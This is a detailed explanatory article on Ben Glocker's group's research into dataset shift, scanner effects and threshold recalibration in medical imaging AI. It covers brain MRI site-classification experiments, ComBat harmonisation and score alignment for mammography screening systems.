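# Ben Glocker on dataset shift, scanner effects and robustness in medical imaging

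## What dataset shift is and how Glocker's group classifies it

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to develop a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. It is common in medical imaging because hospitals use different scanners and settings and treat different patients, all of which affects the images. Since 2019, Ben Glocker, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors have studied how such differences affect models that read brain scans, mammograms and chest X-rays, and whether these effects can be detected or offset.

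The usual way of testing a model does not expose the problem. Developers collect labelled images, train the model on most of them and hold some back for a final test. The held-out images come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the rest, so a good result on them is evidence about those hospitals only. Models often do worse in external validation, which tests them on images from elsewhere. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep-learning studies that used external validation. Most models did worse on the outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a performance drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

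Glocker joined Imperial in 2013 and became Professor in Machine Learning for Imaging in September 2022 (Imperial College London, *Professor Ben Glocker*). His research chair in the safe deployment of medical imaging AI is named after the Royal Academy of Engineering and Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company that makes software for reading mammograms. He had advised Kheiron since 2016 and became its head of machine-learning research in November 2021 (Diagnostics World News, *Dr. Ben Glocker, One of the World's Top Researchers in Machine Learning*, 2021). The American firm DeepHealth bought Kheiron in October 2024, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues disclose in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that Glocker works part-time for DeepHealth. These ties are especially relevant to the group's mammography work, because a company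 that sells breast-screening software has a stake in the results and both of Kheiron's founders co-authored the group's 2023 mammography study.

### Measures of performance

Most of these models give each image a score, and the hospital flags every image whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that are flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that are not. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The operating point is the pair of sensitivity and specificity values that a given threshold produces.

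ROC-AUC (often written AUROC) does not depend on a decision threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so about one in five of the images it scores at 20% should show disease.

A model can keep one of these properties at a new hospital and lose another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes chest X-ray models whose developers had set the thresholds on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On CheXpert, an outside dataset, one model still ranked images for oedema (fluid in the lungs) with a ROC-AUC above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it missed almost every case. Sensitivity rose for some other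 findings. Glocker's group found a related problem in breast screening, where a change of scanner moved scores across a fixed threshold.

The loss in ranking performance varies a good deal. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that ROC-AUC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points when classifiers developed on one chest X-ray archive were applied to two others. Mammography looks harder. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026), Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, with Glocker as last author, put simple classifiers on top of 15 large pretrained image models and tested them on 12 outside datasets. Mean ROC-AUC was 9.2 percentage points lower there than on the home data, both for breast density and for BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram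 looks. It did not fall for cancer status, but the authors regard that result as noisy.

### Five ways for the data to change

To make that question precise, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) work with three quantities in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. X is the image, Y is the target the model should predict from it, and Z is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The scanner turns Z into X imperfectly, and different scanners do so differently.

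The classification also depends on whether the image causes the target or the target causes the image. To tell which, Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. A radiologist would outline a tumour differently on an altered scan, so the image causes the label, and they call this causal prediction. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result. In that case the disease causes the image's appearance, and prediction from the image is anticausal. The same photograph of a mole can be used for either kind of task, depending on whether the label is the biopsy result or the dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious".

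With the direction settled, the joint distribution of the three quantities splits into factors (P(X∣Z) reads "the distribution of images given the anatomy"):

Causal: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X∣Z) · P(Y∣X)

Anticausal: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z∣Y) · P(X∣Z)

The two lines contain five different factors, and each kind of shift is a change in one of them while the others stay the same.

| Shift | What changes | Direction | Clinical example |
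|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z), the range of anatomies | Causal | Developers train a model to outline the prostate on younger men; the clinic sees older ones |
| Annotation | P(Y∣X), the label that people give to the same image | Causal | Senior radiologists outline the tumours at one centre, trainees at another |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the condition is | Anticausal | A model comes from an archive rich in cancers and goes into screening, where cancer is rare |
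| Manifestation | P(Z∣Y), what the disease does to the body | Anticausal | Patients in one region reach a doctor later, with larger tumours |
| Acquisition | P(X∣Z), how anatomy becomes an image | Either | The hospital replaces its scanner with another maker's |

Population shift and manifestation shift are easy to confuse because patients' bodies look different in both. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses the scheme to stress-test imaging models, distinguishes them by whether the difference is related to the target. For example, larger prostates in older men are a population shift, and cancers that look different from those in the training set are a manifestation shift.

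Prevalence can differ widely between public datasets. In the mammography benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, 1,310 of 1,775 exams (74%) in the Chinese dataset CMMD have cancer, compared with under 3% in the British dataset OPTIMAM. Castro and colleagues point out that developers can also cause a prevalence shift by balancing the classes during training.

Annotation also differs between datasets in the same benchmark. Some derive cancer status from the radiologist's BI-RADS grade and others from coarse categories such as normal, benign and abnormal, which the benchmark paper gives as the reason to distrust the cancer average. Such differences can even raise a model's score on outside data. The chest X-ray classifiers from NIH scored higher on the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR than on NIH's own data (0.893 against 0.829 for one of them). *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors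 at a new hospital?* suggests this is because VinDr-CXR has cleaner labels, which came from a panel's consensus, while NIH's were text-mined from reports.

The group's terms have changed since 2020. Castro and colleagues matched population shift to what machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, and acquisition shift to domain shift. By 2024, Roschewitz and colleagues were using "covariate shift" for both, because both change how the images look. The later usage suits a method that takes only images as input, but it loses a distinction that the 2020 paper had introduced Z to make.

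### The prostate example

Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer project in which two shifts occur at once. A team has collected MRI scans for research on a high-resolution 3-tesla (3 T) scanner, mostly from younger men. It now wants to use a model trained on those scans in ordinary clinics, which have 1.5 T scanners and generally older patients. The difference in image quality is acquisition shift. Older men's prostates also differ in size and appearance, which is population shift. Castro and colleagues warn that this combination can lead to confounding, where the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer.

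They explain the mechanism only in a diagram. It also requires a training set with both kinds of scan, because a model trained only on 3 T scans cannot associate image quality with anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team adds clinic scans to its research scans. Of 1,000 research scans at 3 T, 100 come from men with cancer. Of 1,000 clinic scans at 1.5 T, 400 do, because the clinic patients are older and prostate cancer is more common in older men. The weaker scanner then produced 80% of the cancer scans but only 40% of the healthy ones. This difference is due to age, but in the images it looks like a link between blur and cancer.

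A model that measured only sharpness and ignored the prostate would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on this collection. It would do equally well on held-out scans from the same collection, which have the same mix of patients and scanners. In a hospital that scans everybody on one machine, its ROC-AUC would drop to 0.5, no better than chance. In a hospital that sends its older patients to a new 3 T scanner, it would give the men at highest risk the lowest scores. A real model would presumably rely partly on this shortcut and partly on anatomy, and nobody could tell from the held-out result how much it relied on each. Glocker's 2019 experiment on brain scans tested whether standard processing removes such traces of the scanner.

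### Why the kind of shift matters

Each remedy assumes that only one factor has changed. Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct. If diseased and healthy images each look as they did before, so that P(X∣Y) is fixed, and the prevalence at the new site is known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. For example, a model trained on a dataset in which half the patients had cancer might give an image a cancer probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In a screening population where 1% have cancer, the correction divides the odds by 99, and the probability becomes about 4%. The order of the images does not change, so ROC-AUC stays the same, but calibration improves greatly. Roschewitz and colleagues state the condition as P(Y∣X) being fixed, but this looks like a slip, since the correction changes P(Y∣X).

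Pure population shift should in theory need no correction, because the relation between image and label is the same for the new patients. Castro and colleagues say this holds only if the model is flexible enough to have learned that relation properly and the training data cover the kinds of patients it will be used on. If the model is too simple, developers can give more weight to the training images that resemble those of the new patients. If the training data don't cover some patients, such as men older than any in the training set, the model's performance on them isn't guaranteed.

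The usual measures for acquisition shift are to align the images and bring their intensities to a common range. If that is not enough, researchers harmonise the pooled images, which means processing them to remove the differences between sites. Harmonisation assumes that these differences come from the equipment. If one site has more sick patients, forcing the two sets of images to match can remove signs of disease along with the scanner effects. Castro and colleagues note that such methods may fail or do harm when prevalence changes.

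A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and correct for prevalence when the images have changed. If a new scanner produces images with higher contrast and the model's scores rise across the board, a prevalence correction that estimates the amount of disease from those scores will overestimate it and raise the probabilities further. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the wrong remedy may severely harm performance or calibration, and that a change in the images can shift a model's scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. A hospital may therefore be unable to tell from the scores alone which change has occurred.

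Annotation and manifestation shift have no general remedy, and more images from the original site would not help with either. If two centres label the same image differently, a model trained on one centre's labels will be wrong by the other's standard, and someone has to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them by hand. If the disease itself looks different, Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about how it differs.

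All of this requires knowing which factor has changed. In the preprint of the same paper, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) observe that images arriving after deployment have no ground-truth labels, which makes it difficult or impossible to assess performance, let alone identify the cause of a decline. A causal diagram does not supply that knowledge. In the published version, they concede that causal reasoning by itself may not solve any of the mismatch problems. It does let researchers write down their assumptions so that others can dispute them, and Castro, Walker and Glocker call identifying those assumptions the real challenge. Researchers also make an assumption when they leave out an arrow, namely that one thing has no direct effect on another. The prostate team can draw its diagram correctly only if somebody recorded each man's age and which scanner was used.

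## The 2019 experiment on brain scans from two scanners

In the prostate example, the scanner and the patients change together. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tried to change only the scanner. They took brain MRI scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, the Cambridge Centre for Ageing and Neuroscience (Cam-CAN) and UK Biobank. They matched the two groups for age and sex, with 146 women in each. Neither study focused on people with a known brain disease.

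The scanners were also very similar. Both were 3 T Siemens machines with 32-channel head coils, and both produced images at 1 mm resolution with the same type of scan. The main differences were the model (a TIM Trio in Cambridge, a Skyra at UK Biobank) and some timing settings. Glocker and colleagues call this setup "somewhat" of a best case, because matching is meant to remove population shift and researchers who pool scans can rarely match people this well. If a classifier can tell these two sources apart, it should be able to separate the sources in ordinary pooled data more easily.

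### Recognising the scanner

The team first processed the scans with steps common in brain imaging. They turned every scan to the same orientation, removed the skull and corrected gradual changes in brightness across the image. They then aligned each brain to a standard template in two ways. Rigid alignment only shifts and rotates the brain, while affine alignment also stretches and shears it so that all brains end up roughly the same size. Finally, they rescaled the intensities inside each brain to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

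They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict which study a scan came from. They trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The forests reached 96.96% after rigid alignment and 98.82% after affine alignment, the latter being 7 mistakes in 592 people. Two other ways of normalising the intensities gave similar results. The differences between the studies are not obvious to the eye.

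Grey-matter maps did not solve the problem either. Such a map gives the probability that each point in the brain is grey matter, so it ought to depend more on anatomy than on the scanner. On maps from the program FAST, the source was recognised with 93.24% accuracy. On maps from another program, SPM12, accuracy rose from 80.24% with rigid alignment to 96.62% with non-linear alignment, which warps each brain to fit the template more closely. Glocker and colleagues suggest that interpolation may explain the increase, since stretching an image means computing new values between the old ones, but they did not test this.

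### Sex classification and brain size

Being able to identify the scanner from a scan matters only if the scanner also affects other predictions. To test whether it does, the team trained random forests to predict a person's sex, with the scans arranged in seven ways.

| Scans used | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched | 82.60% | 79.73% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.42% | 77.70% |
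| UK Biobank only | 84.46% | 81.08% |
| Train on Cam-CAN, test on UK Biobank | 81.42% | 73.65% |
| Train on UK Biobank, test on Cam-CAN | 78.04% | 62.16% |
| 80/20 sex split at one site, 20/80 at the other | 85.87% | 84.78% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.59% | 98.99% |

A cross-site result is best compared with that of a model trained at the test site. With affine alignment, the Cam-CAN model got 73.65% on UK Biobank, while the UK Biobank model got 81.08%. On Cam-CAN, the UK Biobank model got 62.16% and the Cam-CAN model got 77.70%, or 184 correct answers against 230. With rigid alignment, both gaps were only about 3 points. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven points between two results on 296 people. The rigid gaps may therefore be noise and the smaller affine gap is borderline, but the larger affine gap is too big to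 be explained by chance alone.

Brain size probably explains why the alignment matters so much. Men's brains are larger on average, and overall size should look much the same on either scanner. Rigid alignment preserves size but affine alignment largely removes it, so the classifier has to use subtler features, which evidently carry over less well between scanners. Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023) note in *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* that when earlier studies controlled for brain volume, accuracy often fell to 70% or below. The affine results within each study are higher than that, possibly because some trace of size remained.

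### When sex and site go together

The last two rows of the table show what happens when the scanner is linked to the answer, as in the prostate example. Suppose a dataset has 100 women and 100 men, with 80 of the women and 20 of the men at one site and the rest at the other. A model could ignore anatomy, call everyone from the first site a woman and everyone from the second a man, and be right for 160 of the 200 people.

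If all the women come from one site and all the men from the other, the same rule is always right. The affine classifier reached 98.99% in this arrangement, almost the same as the 98.82% that the other forests had achieved at recognising the study. Affine alignment lowered accuracy on the matched data, by removing a real difference between the sexes, but raised it here. A classifier that relied on anatomy should have got worse in both cases.

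With the 80/20 split, the effect was smaller. Accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than on the matched data, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a figure of 85%. Accuracy on the matched data fell between the accuracies for the two single sites, although the scanner was just as recognisable. Glocker and colleagues regard the matched-data estimates as realistic. That is fair for these two sites, but the cross-site results suggest that the estimates may be too high for a third.

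### The argument for testing on a left-out site

Glocker and colleagues don't recommend a testing procedure. They conclude that harmonisation is still an open problem and that pooled data need particular care. But their results do support an argument for testing models on a site that contributed nothing to the training data:

1. Scans contain scanner effects, traces of the equipment or protocol, that survive standard processing.
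2. A model may use these traces if they help to predict the label. In pooled data they often will, because sites differ in whom they scan.
3. Test scans from the same sites have the same link between scanner and label, so they reward the shortcut.
4. At a new site the link may be absent or reversed, and accuracy can fall. Only a test on such a site would reveal this.

Much larger studies have since found that scanner effects survive processing, a claim that one pair of sites supports only weakly. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, pooled 35,320 scans from 17 studies. They trained a random forest to predict which study a scan came from using measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness, and it was right 71.5% of the time, against 7.8% by chance. Some of this was due to population shift, since age and sex alone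 gave 37.9%. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, identified which of 41 sites a scan came from with 85% accuracy, and matching the intensities to a reference brain made no difference. Accuracy was still 54% with maps that record only how far each region had to stretch or shrink to fit a template.

It is less certain how much of the signal comes from the scanner. Matching for age and sex doesn't rule out other differences between Cam-CAN and UK Biobank volunteers, such as how much they moved their heads. Researchers would have to scan the same people on both machines to settle this.

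The signal can be present without a model using it. The experiment with all the women at one site is an extreme case, and predicting sex from a brain scan has no clinical purpose. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction about patients' protected characteristics, noting that a model may encode them but that it is unclear how to establish that it uses them.

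*Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues, 2023) provides a more realistic case. The team trained networks to recognise Parkinson's disease separately on scans from each of three manufacturers. The Parkinson's study had too few scans of healthy people from GE and Philips scanners, so the team borrowed many from an Alzheimer's study. Their best network reached 88% on GE scans and 82% on Philips scans, but only 72% on Siemens scans, where they had borrowed few. They suggest that the borrowed scans may explain the difference. If so, the networks may have been partly recognising which study a scan came from, not the disease.

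Accuracy drops at a new site, but the size of the drop varies a great deal. Robinson, Dou and colleagues (2020), in *Image-level Harmonization of Multi-Site Data using Image-and-Spatial Transformer Networks*, a paper from Glocker's group, repeated the sex classification task on the same two studies with neural networks and affine alignment. The network trained on UK Biobank fell from 84.3% on that study to 54.8% on Cam-CAN, and the network trained on Cam-CAN fell from 91.6% to 64.3% on UK Biobank. These drops are larger than in 2019, but they reflect age as well as the scanner, because the team deliberately gave Cam-CAN a wider age range (30 to 87, against 48 to 71). When they matched the age ranges and predicted age instead of sex, the average error at the new site rose by less than a year, whichever study they trained on.

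*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (2026) reports a sex classifier with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on UK Biobank and 0.85 to 0.91 on three outside datasets. For Alzheimer's disease, Kushol and colleagues' best network scored 71% when trained on Philips scans and tested on the other two makers' scans, whereas networks trained on those makers' own scans scored 86% and 88%. But when trained on GE scans, it scored 86% on the other makers' scans, with hardly any loss.

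The argument still holds despite this variation, because it depends only on the possibility that performance will fall. If anything, the variation is a reason to run the test, since nobody could have predicted from results at the training site which models would fail. But testing on one left-out site is not enough, because in 2019 the drop between the same two sites was 7 points in one direction and 16 in the other.

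### Harmonisation with ComBat

If harmonisation removed scanner effects, left-out sites would matter less. The 2019 abstract suggests that current approaches to harmonisation cannot remove scanner-specific bias. This claim is broader than the experiment, which tested standard image processing. The paper cites ComBat, the best-known statistical harmonisation method, but the team did not run it.

ComBat came from genetics, where it corrects for differences between laboratory batches. Researchers usually apply it to measurements taken from scans, such as the thickness of each region of the cortex, and not to the images. It assumes that each measurement y has the form

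y = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, βx is the effect of traits worth keeping (such as age and sex), and ε is the person's own deviation. The site adds an offset γ and multiplies the deviation by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and replaces y with

α + βx + (y − α − βx − γ) / δ

For example, suppose that people of a certain age and sex have an average thickness of 2.5 mm in some region, and that one scanner adds 0.1 mm and increases deviations from the average by a quarter. ComBat would correct a measurement of 2.85 mm from that scanner to 2.5 + 0.25/1.25 = 2.7 mm. For sites with few scans, ComBat makes its estimates more stable by also using information from the other measurements.

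ComBat works better on such measurements than the abstract would suggest. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* (Chen, Beer and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the cortical thickness of 505 people from 64 sites. Before harmonisation, a random forest distinguished Siemens scanners from others with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. ComBat reduced this to 0.66. The team's extension, CovBat, which also corrects differences in how measurements vary together, reduced it to 0.46, about chance. The ROC-AUC for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.74 to 0.78 with ComBat and 0.79 with CovBat.

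Wachinger and colleagues got a weaker result with more varied data. ComBat lowered the accuracy of identifying a scan's study by its brain volumes from 69% to 50%, still well above the 37.9% achieved using age and sex alone. A cruder method, which gives every site the same mean and spread, lowered it to 43% but also removed almost all of the relation between brain volumes and age. ComBat did improve age predictions for studies left out of training.

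Both sets of gains may be somewhat overstated. Chen and colleagues included each person's diagnosis among the traits to keep, and Wachinger and colleagues' ComBat model keeps age, so the correction seems to have used the answers that the models were supposed to predict. A hospital wouldn't have those answers for new patients. ComBat also needs scans from a site to estimate that site's γ and δ, so it can't prepare a model for a new scanner in advance.

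The abstract's claim is better supported for whole images, which the 2019 experiment used. Kushol and colleagues applied ComBat to every point in the scan, and in most cases this did not improve accuracy on other makers' scanners. The accuracy of one Alzheimer's network fell from 83% to 69%.

Robinson and colleagues had more success with a network that converts the training images to look like those from the new site. One part changes contrast and brightness, another changes shape, and training continues until a second network cannot reliably distinguish converted scans from real ones. The team then retrained the sex classifier on the converted scans, which keep their original labels. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 80.9% on Cam-CAN and from 64.3% to 86.2% on UK Biobank. The 80.9% is still more than 10 points below what a network trained on Cam-CAN achieved there. The method needs images from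 the new site, but not labels. For age prediction, the average error in one direction fell only from 4.61 to 4.57 years.

### The cost of removing the site signal

Large pretrained models have not solved the problem. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the site from the internal features of such models, using scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 with a model pretrained on brain scans and 0.96 with an untrained copy that had random weights, so pretraining had not created the signal. It also scored 0.95 on the raw images after Rahbar had shrunk them to 12 × 12 × 12 points, too coarse to show much anatomy. However, Rahbar did not remove the skull from the images or align the brains, so we can learn little from this result about whether careful processing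 would have helped.

Rahbar then removed the signal by repeatedly training a site classifier on the model's features and deleting the directions the classifier relied on. This cut the site score from 0.94 to 0.07. Predictions of sex at left-out sites improved slightly, but not significantly.

Removing the site signal did, however, sharply reduce performance in segmentation, where the model outlines the structures of the brain. Before the removal, a model whose final stage had learned from only two sites reached a Dice score of 0.84 at left-out sites (Dice measures overlap with the reference outline, and 1 is perfect). The site signal had done no obvious harm, although the score may be inflated because the reference outlines came from software designed to be robust to scanner differences. When Rahbar deleted the site directions at every stage of the model, Dice fell to 0.18, and for the hippocampus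 it fell from 0.832 to 0.004. Deleting the same number of random directions left Dice at 0.83, so the directions that identified the site must also have carried anatomical information.

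## How a change of mammography scanner upsets a fixed decision threshold

In the brain-scan experiments, models became less accurate on a new scanner. In breast screening, a model can do harm on a new scanner even if it ranks women as well as it did before, because what happens to each woman depends on whether her score is above or below a threshold.

Suppose a model flags every woman who scores 0.50 or more. Five healthy women score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and two women with cancer score 0.55 and 0.70. The model flags both cancers and one healthy woman. The clinic then buys a scanner whose images raise every score by 0.25. The women's ranking doesn't change, so the ROC-AUC stays at 0.90 (the woman with cancer scores higher in nine of the ten pairings with a healthy woman). But the model now flags three healthy women, and specificity falls from 80% to 40%. If the new scanner had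 lowered every score by 0.25, the model would have missed both cancers.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues measured this effect on real mammograms and proposed a correction. They trained a standard image classifier on 12,285 cases from OPTIMAM, a selection rich in cancers (22.7% of the images were positive). They set the threshold at the point where sensitivity equals specificity on a reference set from Hologic scanners. They then tested the model at that threshold on images from three other makers' scanners.

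| Scanner | Maker and country | Cases | Youden's index before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | Hologic, UK | 3,221 | – | – |
| B | IMS Giotto, Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | Siemens, UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | GE, UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The model's ROC-AUC was about 0.89 on every scanner, so it ranked images equally well on all of them. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially on the three new scanners.

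The team repeated the test on Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images of tissue, where the shift comes from hospitals staining their slides differently. They trained a second model on images from three hospitals and tested it on two others. Again, the model ranked the images about as well as before, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold changed.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

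The correction, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), changes the scores and leaves both the model and the threshold alone. It needs images from the new scanner but no diagnoses, and has three steps:

1. Run the model on the reference set and on a batch of images from the new scanner. For each set, work out the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores at or below any value.
2. Fit a function, made of short straight lines, that maps each score from the new scanner to the reference score with the same rank. If 80% of the new scores are below 0.65 and 80% of the reference scores are below 0.40, then 0.65 becomes 0.40.
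3. Apply this function to every later score from that scanner.

Histogram matching, which image-processing software has long used to standardise brightness, can also align a model's scores on a new scanner with its scores on a reference set. The function keeps the scores in order, so ROC-AUC cannot change. The model then flags about the same share of images on the new scanner as on the reference set.

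The table reports Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With UPA, the index more than doubled on scanner B, to 0.651, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 83% each if the two are equal. It hardly changed on scanners C and D, and it changed by no more than 0.004 on the two Camelyon17 hospitals. In those cases, one of the two measures had risen under the old threshold by about as much as the other had fallen, and UPA reversed both changes.

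The balance between sensitivity and specificity can matter a great deal even when Youden's index stays the same. A sensitivity of 70% with a specificity of 90% gives the same index as 80% and 80%. Among 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, the first combination misses 30 cancers and flags 990 healthy women, while the second misses 20 and flags 1,980. UPA restores the combination a screening programme chose, but on scanners C and D it did not improve the model overall.

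A hospital could also restore the balance by moving the threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to change the scores because this keeps their meaning. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It was 0.13 on the reference set and 0.29 on a new scanner, which UPA reduced to 0.14. Even 0.13 is large when only 2.5% of the reference images show cancer. The error is probably this large because cancer was much more common in the training data. UPA does not correct it, because the method only restores the calibration the model had on the reference set.

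### Scanner changes over time

Moving to a new site was the first of four scenarios. In the second, a clinic gradually replaces scanner A with scanner B, and in the third it adds B alongside A. The team simulated 250 cases a week, rising to 500 in the third scenario, and refitted UPA for each scanner every week using the previous two weeks of images. UPA kept sensitivity and specificity about equal, whereas without it the balance between them drifted as scanner B handled a larger share of the cases.

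The fourth scenario is an update to the scanner's image-processing software, which the team simulated by sharpening scanner A's images. The balance shifted suddenly, and UPA restored it soon after.

UPA recovered the balance with as few as 250 cases from the new scanner, and its results were close to their best with 500 such cases and 1,000 reference cases. Many screening sites see 500 women within days.

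### Scanner or population?

The largest shift occurred on scanner B, whose images all came from Hungary. The Hungarian programme invites women aged 45 to 65 every two years, while the British one invites women aged 50 to 70 every three. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the scanner and how much from differences in the women screened.

One of the three anonymous reviewers raised this point, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Roschewitz and colleagues accepted that the populations may differ but replied that UPA had recovered the balance anyway. This is a fair defence of the method on these data, but it doesn't establish that acquisition shift caused the problem. If women at a new site score higher because more of them have suspicious-looking breasts, UPA will also remove that difference, as if it were a scanner effect.

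### When prevalence changes

UPA assumes that disease is about as common at the new site as in the reference set. Suppose that 50% of the reference patients are ill and the model flags 50% of the reference set, but 70% of patients at the new site are ill. After alignment, the model still flags 50%, so among 1,000 new patients it flags 500, although 700 are ill. Even if every flag is correct, it misses 200 ill patients, so sensitivity cannot exceed 500/700, or 71%. This limit applies even to a perfect model, which would do better without alignment.

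The danger is much smaller in screening, where few women have cancer. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 83%, a model flags about 17.7% of women. If prevalence doubled, it would flag about 18.3%, and alignment would remove only that increase. The assumption is far riskier in a clinic for patients with symptoms, where referral patterns can change the share who are ill by tens of percentage points.

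The team tested UPA on Camelyon17 images with prevalence shift but no acquisition shift. The more prevalence changed, the more UPA altered the scores, which they present as evidence that UPA can detect prevalence shift. But UPA also alters the scores when the scanner changes, so a large correction is a sign of a shift but doesn't show which kind. If a site knows its new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match that prevalence before aligning the scores.

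### The reviewers' other objections

The same reviewer raised a more basic concern, asking what would stop an automatic system from using UPA to correct a shift it was not designed for. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that hospitals should monitor patient characteristics alongside the scores and could wait a few days before applying a correction, to give staff time to look for other causes. The published paper advises against automatic recalibration when too little is known about the cause of a shift. Much of the objection therefore stands, since the hospital must diagnose the problem before automatic correction is safe. The group's later work on identifying the type of shift addresses this need for diagnosis.

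The reviewer also argued that detectors and processing differ so much between manufacturers that ROC-AUC will change, and that realigning scores can't fix this. The team replied that ROC-AUC had held steady on every scanner they tried, but agreed that UPA would work less well if ROC-AUC fell. Another reviewer thought the original title was too broad, so the team added "under acquisition shift" to it. That reviewer also found the method so simple that it would be surprising if companies weren't already using it.

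### Commercial systems

Roschewitz and colleagues only simulated a software update, but a real one had already disrupted a commercial product in Scotland. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, Kheiron's breast-screening system, on 55,916 past examinations, all from one model of Hologic scanner. Mia's ROC-AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0% for further tests. Kheiron had previously calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model.

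Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a new threshold, which exposed a second problem. On each of four machines, the share of women Mia flagged per month jumped when the machine received a software upgrade, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The radiologists' recall rate hardly changed. This is better evidence of acquisition shift than the Hungarian comparison, because the clinic and its machines stayed the same, and a sudden change in the women screened is unlikely to have coincided with upgrades on different dates.

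With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers in the test data, compared with 298 at the original threshold. Two of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but academics evaluated the results in a secure system that the company could not access.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the opposite failure in the Swiss canton of St Gallen. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each case from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, first for all devices together (23) and then for each device.

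| Device | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

At the shared threshold, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images. Scores on Philips images were about 10 points lower even after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and they suspect this is why the scores were lower.

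A threshold that is too high for a new scanner is harder to notice than one that is too low, which overwhelms the clinic with recalls. When the threshold is too high, recalls fall, and the missed cancers may come to light only months or years later.

Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, with no loss of sensitivity. Blum and colleagues, who worked for the University of St Gallen and a regional cancer charity rather than iCAD, still consider performance on the Philips device poor. They suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain devices, but they have little evidence for this. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, two of them diagnosed within a year of a clear screening result, and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. The team also chose the thresholds on the same cases they tested them on,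 which tends to make results look better than they are.

A system that performs well on past images can still need a new threshold when it is used on new cases. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was not meaningfully worse. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold.

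### Two large evaluations with better results

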